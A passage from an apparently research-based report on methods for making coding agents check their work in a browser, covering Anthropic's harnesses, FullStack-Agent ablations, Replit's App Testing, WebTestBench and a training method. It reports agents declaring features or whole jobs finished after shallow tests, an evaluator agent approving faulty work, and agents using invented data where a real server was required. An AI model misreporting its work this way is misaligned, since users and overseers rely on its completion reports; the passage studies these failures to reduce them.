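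The repair took about 629 lines of code in 17 files. Raph argues that agents make such gaps more likely, because they build exactly what a specification describes without asking what it omits, and because their many tests create false confidence. One project can't establish that, and the older version of the system had the same gap. Raph, who wrote the account largely with an agent's help, also accepts that an ordinary integration test would have found the fault. The specification stated that starting an agent session already worked, and the agents built on that statement without testing it.

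## Attempts to make agents check what the user will see

An agent on Raph's project could have found the missing prompt by submitting one real task and waiting for a result. Developers and researchers have tried several ways to get agents to run such checks before handing over their work. They have given agents a browser and told them to use it, made browser checks use fewer resources, had a second agent judge the result, and trained models on examples of good checking. Controlled comparisons support dedicated testing tools and one training method. The evidence for the other approaches comes mostly from companies describing their own products.

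### A browser and a list of features

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes an attempt to have Claude build a copy of the claude.ai chat site over many sessions, each started with no memory of the earlier ones. Claude often marked a feature as finished after running unit tests or sending the server a request with curl, without noticing that the feature didn't work end to end. Sometimes, in a later session, Claude saw how much of the site already existed and declared the whole job done.

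Anthropic's engineers responded by having the first session expand the user's request into a file of more than 200 features, each described as something a user does. In Anthropic's example, a user opens a new chat, types a question, presses enter and sees a reply. Every feature was first marked as failing. Later sessions worked on one feature at a time and were told to change only that mark in the file. The engineers also gave Claude a browser through Puppeteer, a tool that lets a program control a browser, and told it to test as a person would.

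For the web shop, an entry might tell the agent to apply SAVE10 and check that the total falls to £45. An agent that follows those steps will run into the wrong field name without having to work out what to look for. Each session also began with the agent starting the site and holding a short test chat, which could reveal faults left by an earlier session. The agents in *FeatureArc* had no such routine and rarely noticed these faults.

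Anthropic reports a dramatic improvement from the browser tools but gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of the browser from that of the list or the instruction. Features that relied on the browser's built-in alert boxes, which Puppeteer didn't show Claude, tended to have more bugs. This suggests that seeing the page mattered, although those features may also have been harder to build.

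In this design the agent still judges its own work. If it marks that work as passing after a careless test, the next session will rely on the mark just as a user relies on a completion report.

Anthropic gives its customers similar advice in *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a page from a training course. The page calls a browser or screenshot tool "crucial" for work on interfaces, but leaves the engineer to set one up. It also recommends giving Claude a target it can check on its own, such as a server address that returns a success code and a new field. The broken coupon feature could meet such a target if the agent wrote the request itself.

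Claude Code can also run a script, called a Stop hook, whenever Claude tries to finish, and the script can send Claude back to work. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, Claude Code ends the turn anyway after the hook has blocked it eight times in a row. A hook limits the agent's freedom to decide when to stop, but it enforces only the check somebody wrote, so a hook that runs mocked unit tests would let Claude stop with the coupon field still broken. The same guide recommends asking for evidence, such as a command's output or a screenshot, instead of a claim of success. The shop owner would learn much more from a screenshot of the £50 total than from the sentence "The coupon field now works".

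### What happens without the testing tools

*FullStack-Agent* includes the kind of comparison that Anthropic's account lacks. Its system builds websites with one agent that plans, one that writes the server and one that writes the pages. The page-writing agent can instruct a testing tool on what to try. The tool starts the site and monitors the terminal and browser for error messages while another model operates the page. If an error appears, that model works out which action caused it, and the tool passes the analysis back to the page-writing agent. This helps the agent trace a fault from the page to the code, which is one of the difficulties of checking work in a browser.

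The server-writing agent has a simpler tool. It starts the server, sends one request, and returns both the reply and the server's own messages. The researchers removed these tools in turn and tested the system on the same 101 website requests, with the same model each time:

| Testing tools available | Interface tests | Server tests | Database tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64.7% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
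| Server tool only | 51.9% | 76.6% | 75.6% |
| Page tool only | 62.1% | 57.9% | 76.6% |
| Neither | 51.0% | 61.9% | 74.8% |

Each tool mainly improved the part of the website it tested. Removing the page tool lowered the interface score by 12.8 percentage points and the server score by 1.2. Removing the server tool lowered the server score by 19.9 points and the interface score by 2.6. Agents with only the server tool produced pages hardly better than those they produced with no testing tool. This is the best evidence so far that the level at which agents check their work affects what the user receives.

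The server score was four points higher with neither tool than with the page tool alone. There is no obvious reason for a page tool to lower the server score, so differences of that size may be chance. The 12.8-point loss on the interface is much larger.

The agents could still test without these tools, because they had a terminal and could write their own requests. The server-writing agent averaged 115.5 rounds without the server tool and 74.9 with it, and its work was worse without the tool. So convenience seems to matter even when a more laborious check is available, which supports the explanation based on effort. But the researchers don't report how often the agents tested in each condition, so the gain could come from more frequent tests, better tests or clearer error messages.

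FullStack-Bench, the benchmark used for these scores, has a stricter rule than most. A model operates each page, and a result counts only if the database records show the activity the action required. This rule lowered the system's interface score only slightly, from 67.8% to 64.7%. A partly successful interface test counts as half.

The effect was much larger for WebGen-Agent, an earlier system by Lu and colleagues running on the same model. Its server score fell from 67.2% to 39.6%, so in more than a quarter of all server tests the reply looked right but the database activity didn't support it. The researchers had explicitly told WebGen-Agent and the other systems in the comparison to build a real server, but many of them still used made-up data instead.

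### Making the check cheap enough to repeat

Replit sells its agent to people who don't program, so it can't expect its users to find and describe faults. Catasta (2025) says in *The Three Pillars of Autonomy*, a talk about the agent, that users ran into "painted doors" in many of its applications. These are buttons that do nothing, or pages that show invented data instead of records from the database. The first version of the agent relied on users to try the features and report back, but they didn't want to spend time testing.

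By Replit's internal count, more than 30% of individual features were broken when the agent first built them, and almost every application had at least one broken feature. These are a vendor's own figures, and Catasta gives no sample size or method. The second figure also adds little to the first. If each of ten features has an independent 30% chance of being broken, the chance that at least one is broken is

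1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Replit wanted a check that cost less than having a model look at screenshots and move a mouse. Its agent therefore writes short Playwright programs that open a page, fill in a form, press a button and check the result. One such program adds a task to a to-do list, reloads the page and checks that the task is still there, which would catch an app that displays tasks without saving them. The agent can rerun the program after later changes. It also reads the database and the logs, and uses screenshots only when these methods fail.

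Catasta says this approach is roughly ten times cheaper and faster than operating the screen. In its launch announcement, Replit claimed the same cost saving but said the approach was only three times faster. The published details don't explain the difference.

Cheaper tests were not enough while one agent both wrote the code and operated the browser. Its context window filled with code changes and page contents, and Catasta says this mixture confused it. Replit moved the testing to a subagent, a second agent that starts with an empty context window and receives only what it needs for the test. When the subagent finishes, the system returns its last observation to the main agent and discards the rest. This keeps most browser output out of the main agent's context window, but the main agent still decides when to test, so it can skip the test if it judges its code good enough.

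Replit (2025) released App Testing in September 2025 as a feature that users can switch on. As Replit's *App Testing* explains, the agent tries out buttons, forms and whole tasks, fixes the problems it finds, and leaves a recording of the browser session, which users can compare with the agent's report. According to Replit's documentation, the feature works only on web applications. GitHub's cloud agent can use its browser in a similar way.

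App Testing can be switched off, so Replit could easily compare results with and without it. The company already runs controlled experiments on most changes to its agent, according to ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a third-party summary of Replit's methods. Replit also developed the ViBench benchmark, but the summary gives no result for self-testing.

The results of such an experiment would need careful interpretation because, as ZenML notes, a fall in cost can mean that the agent has become more efficient or that it has silently stopped doing something useful. If an agent stopped testing its pages, for example, the lower cost would look like a saving until users began to complain.

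### A second agent as the judge

An agent with a good browser tool may still judge its own work too leniently. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), an Anthropic engineer's account of a later harness, reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Rajasekaran therefore had a separate agent judge the work.

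A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, and a generator writes the application one feature at a time. Before coding each feature, the generator agrees with an evaluator on what "done" means and how to test it. The criteria for a level editor in one game-making program had 27 entries. The evaluator uses Playwright to click through the running application, and also checks the server and database. It scores functionality, visual design, code quality and completeness, and the generator has to try again if any score is too low.

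Rajasekaran had Claude Opus 4.5 build the game-making program twice, once as a single agent and once in the full harness. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible, but when Rajasekaran started a game, the characters appeared and nothing responded to the controls. The code that described the characters had no working connection to the code that ran the game. The harness took six hours and cost $200. Its game was playable, though one wall was too high to jump over.

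The evaluator's reports show what it found by using the program:

| What should work | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the mouse fills a rectangle with tiles | Tiles appeared only where the drag began and ended |
| The user can select and delete a character's starting point | The Delete key needed two stored values, and a click set only one |
| The server can change the order of animation frames | The server read the word "reorder" in the address as a frame number and returned an error |

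As with the coupon, the function that fills a rectangle was already in the code, but releasing the mouse didn't trigger it properly. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) say the code with the frame-order fault had passed its unit tests.

The comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. It covers one request, and the harness cost about 22 times as much, ran 18 times as long and worked from a far more detailed specification. A fairer test would remove only the evaluator, or let the single agent spend $200. Rajasekaran later removed parts of the harness one at a time and concluded that the evaluator was still useful for difficult work, but the account contains no scores for these trials.

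The evaluator was also too lenient at first. Anthropic's post says that "out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent", meaning a poor software tester. In early runs it found real faults, but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler faults. Rajasekaran searched its logs for verdicts a person would disagree with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the verdicts seemed reasonable.

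An agent's drive to finish its own task can't fully explain this leniency, because the evaluator hadn't written the program. Rajasekaran thinks that models are generous towards work by other models, but that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work. This view is based on one engineer's practical experience.

A later run shows how little the judging can cost. Rajasekaran had the harness build a music production program with Claude Opus 4.6, now with the evaluator testing only at the end of each round of building:

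| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, or about 8% of the $124.70 total. The two rounds of further building cost $42.77, but much of that paid for features that the generator should have included the first time. The first evaluation found that users couldn't drag sound clips along the timeline. The second found that the record button changed its appearance without recording anything. Cost is a poor reason to skip a browser check on a project of this size. For a much smaller job, such as a coupon field, the check would be a larger share of the cost.

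The evaluator couldn't hear the music. Prabaker and Wilson report that people who listened to it found the program well developed but the music poor. Even an evaluator that operates the interface correctly misses any part of the result that it can't perceive.

Rajasekaran also found that Opus 4.6 could reliably do some tasks for which Opus 4.5 had needed an evaluator, so the evaluator was an unnecessary expense for those tasks. In the earlier rule for valuing a check, a better model lowers *q*, the chance of a fault, so the same check is worth less. Newer models can probably do even more tasks reliably without an evaluator. But a user who can't tell which tasks a model can do reliably may still want the evaluation.

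### Whether agents can judge a page

All these designs assume that an agent can use a page and tell whether it works. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 100 web applications built with Lovable, an AI website builder. People wrote a checklist for each application, tried every item and recorded whether it passed. They revised the applications until each contained enough faults for a useful test. An agent then received the original request and the running application, and had to write its own checklist, try each item in a browser and give a verdict.

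The ten models did badly. GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, but it found only 33.3% of the faults, and only 25.8% of its fault reports were correct. Claude Opus 4.5 found 16.5%, with 33.0% of its reports correct. The agents sometimes mistook a slow page for a broken one. They also tended to pass an item when they saw no clear sign of a fault.

Part of the problem was deciding what to test. The agents' checklists covered 76% to 83% of the items about stated functions, but only 40% to 54% of the rules that an application should obviously follow, such as not letting two people book the same room at the same time. Using more tokens didn't reliably help. GPT-5.1 used the fewest, about 0.87 million per application, while GPT-5.2 used 7.43 million and had a lower overall score.

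Kong and colleagues then gave the agents the human checklist and changed nothing else. GPT-5.1 found 63.4% of the faults, and its misses fell by almost half. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fault reports were correct 61.0% of the time, up from 32.1%. This is good evidence for writing down, before testing begins, what a user should be able to do, as both of Anthropic's harnesses do.

A list written by an agent may help less than the WebTestBench checklists, which people wrote and then adjusted after using the finished applications. Those items therefore fitted each application better than a list written in advance would. Kong and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks, including WebTestPilot, start from human-written tests, so they can measure how well an agent carries out a test but not whether it would have thought of the test.

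The models in WebTestBench date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones are probably better. WebTestBench's task, like Hong and colleagues' open-ended bug search, is also harder than checking a single new feature. The agents did best on data-management applications, where a fault often shows up as a wrong number or a missing record, and the coupon fault is of that kind.

### Training on demonstrated checks

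Luo and colleagues found that terminal agents almost always check their work but miss many errors. They tried to improve the checking by training the model itself, rather than relying on instructions, tools or evaluators. In a common training method, a small model (the student) imitates complete runs by a stronger model (the teacher). The teacher checks only its own work in these runs, and its mistakes differ from the student's, so the student gets no examples of how to find and repair the kind of error it makes.

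In their method, student-conditioned verification distillation, the student works on a task until it has a complete version it could hand in. The teacher then takes over in the same environment, with the same history and a temporary instruction to check the work, repair any fault and check again. The researchers keep the run only if the final result passes the official grader. They then delete the instruction, so the student learns to check, repair and recheck its work without being told.

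The training adjusts the student to minimise

Loss = −E[Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *x*, *h*ₜ)]

Here *x* is the task, *h*ₜ is everything that happened before step *t*, *a*ₜ is the teacher's action at that step and *p* is the student's probability of taking that action. E is the average over the collected runs. The sum covers only the steps after the teacher took over, so the student's own flawed work serves as context but the student isn't trained to repeat it. Some of the candidates were already correct, and those runs train the student to recognize when to stop.

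The researchers compared this method with imitation of complete teacher runs, using the same tasks and about 7,500 examples for each model. They then tested the students on TerminalBench2.1, which resembles the training tasks, and on SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't:

| Student model | Test | Before training | Complete teacher runs | Teacher takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench2.1 | 26.59% | 27.72% | 36.33% |
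| | SWE-bench Verified | 62.00% | 36.13% | 59.80% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench2.1 | 46.44% | 55.06% | 63.30% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 70.53% | 64.13% | 72.73% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench2.1 | 38.20% | 45.32% | 49.81% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 65.73% | 53.47% | 70.00% |

On TerminalBench2.1, the new method raised accuracy by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points over the untrained models and by 4.49 to 8.61 points over ordinary imitation. On SWE-bench Verified, ordinary imitation lowered the smallest model's score by almost 26 points. The new method lowered that model's score by about two points and improved the other two models' scores.

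Better checking accounts for only part of the gain. Luo and colleagues split a model's final accuracy into the share of candidates that were correct from the start, plus the share it later fixed, minus the share it later broke. Averaged over the three models, the share correct from the start rose by 5.50 points, although the training never directly rewarded better first versions. The net gain from changes after the first candidate rose by 7.24 points, a little over half of the total improvement.

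Another experiment tested whether it matters whose work the teacher corrects. The researchers trained the 9B model on four sets of examples that differed only in which model had written the candidates. It scored 33.33% with its own candidates, 29.21% with the teacher's, and between 31% and 32% with those from each of the two other Qwen models. Each score is an average of three test runs, and some varied by several points between runs, so the ranking is tentative, but it supports the idea that a model learns to check best from its own mistakes.

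On tasks that all versions could solve, the trained models needed 12.0% to 35.6% fewer rounds than before training, so they weren't simply checking for longer. They wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text but used slightly to moderately fewer tokens in total, because the harness sent them the growing record fewer times.

All of this took place in terminals, so the results don't show that the method would lead an agent to open a browser. *FullStack-Agent* trained a model on websites, but for a different purpose. An agent copied existing websites into empty projects, and a program edited the records of its work to look as if it had started from scratch. Training on 10,000 such records raised a small model's interface score from 37.2% to 46.9%. Because the agent was copying finished code, the records probably contain few cases of it finding and fixing its own mistakes. To teach browser checks the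 way Luo and colleagues taught terminal checks, a teacher would have to take over after the student finished a web page, press the buttons and fix what failed. The grader would also have to use the page.
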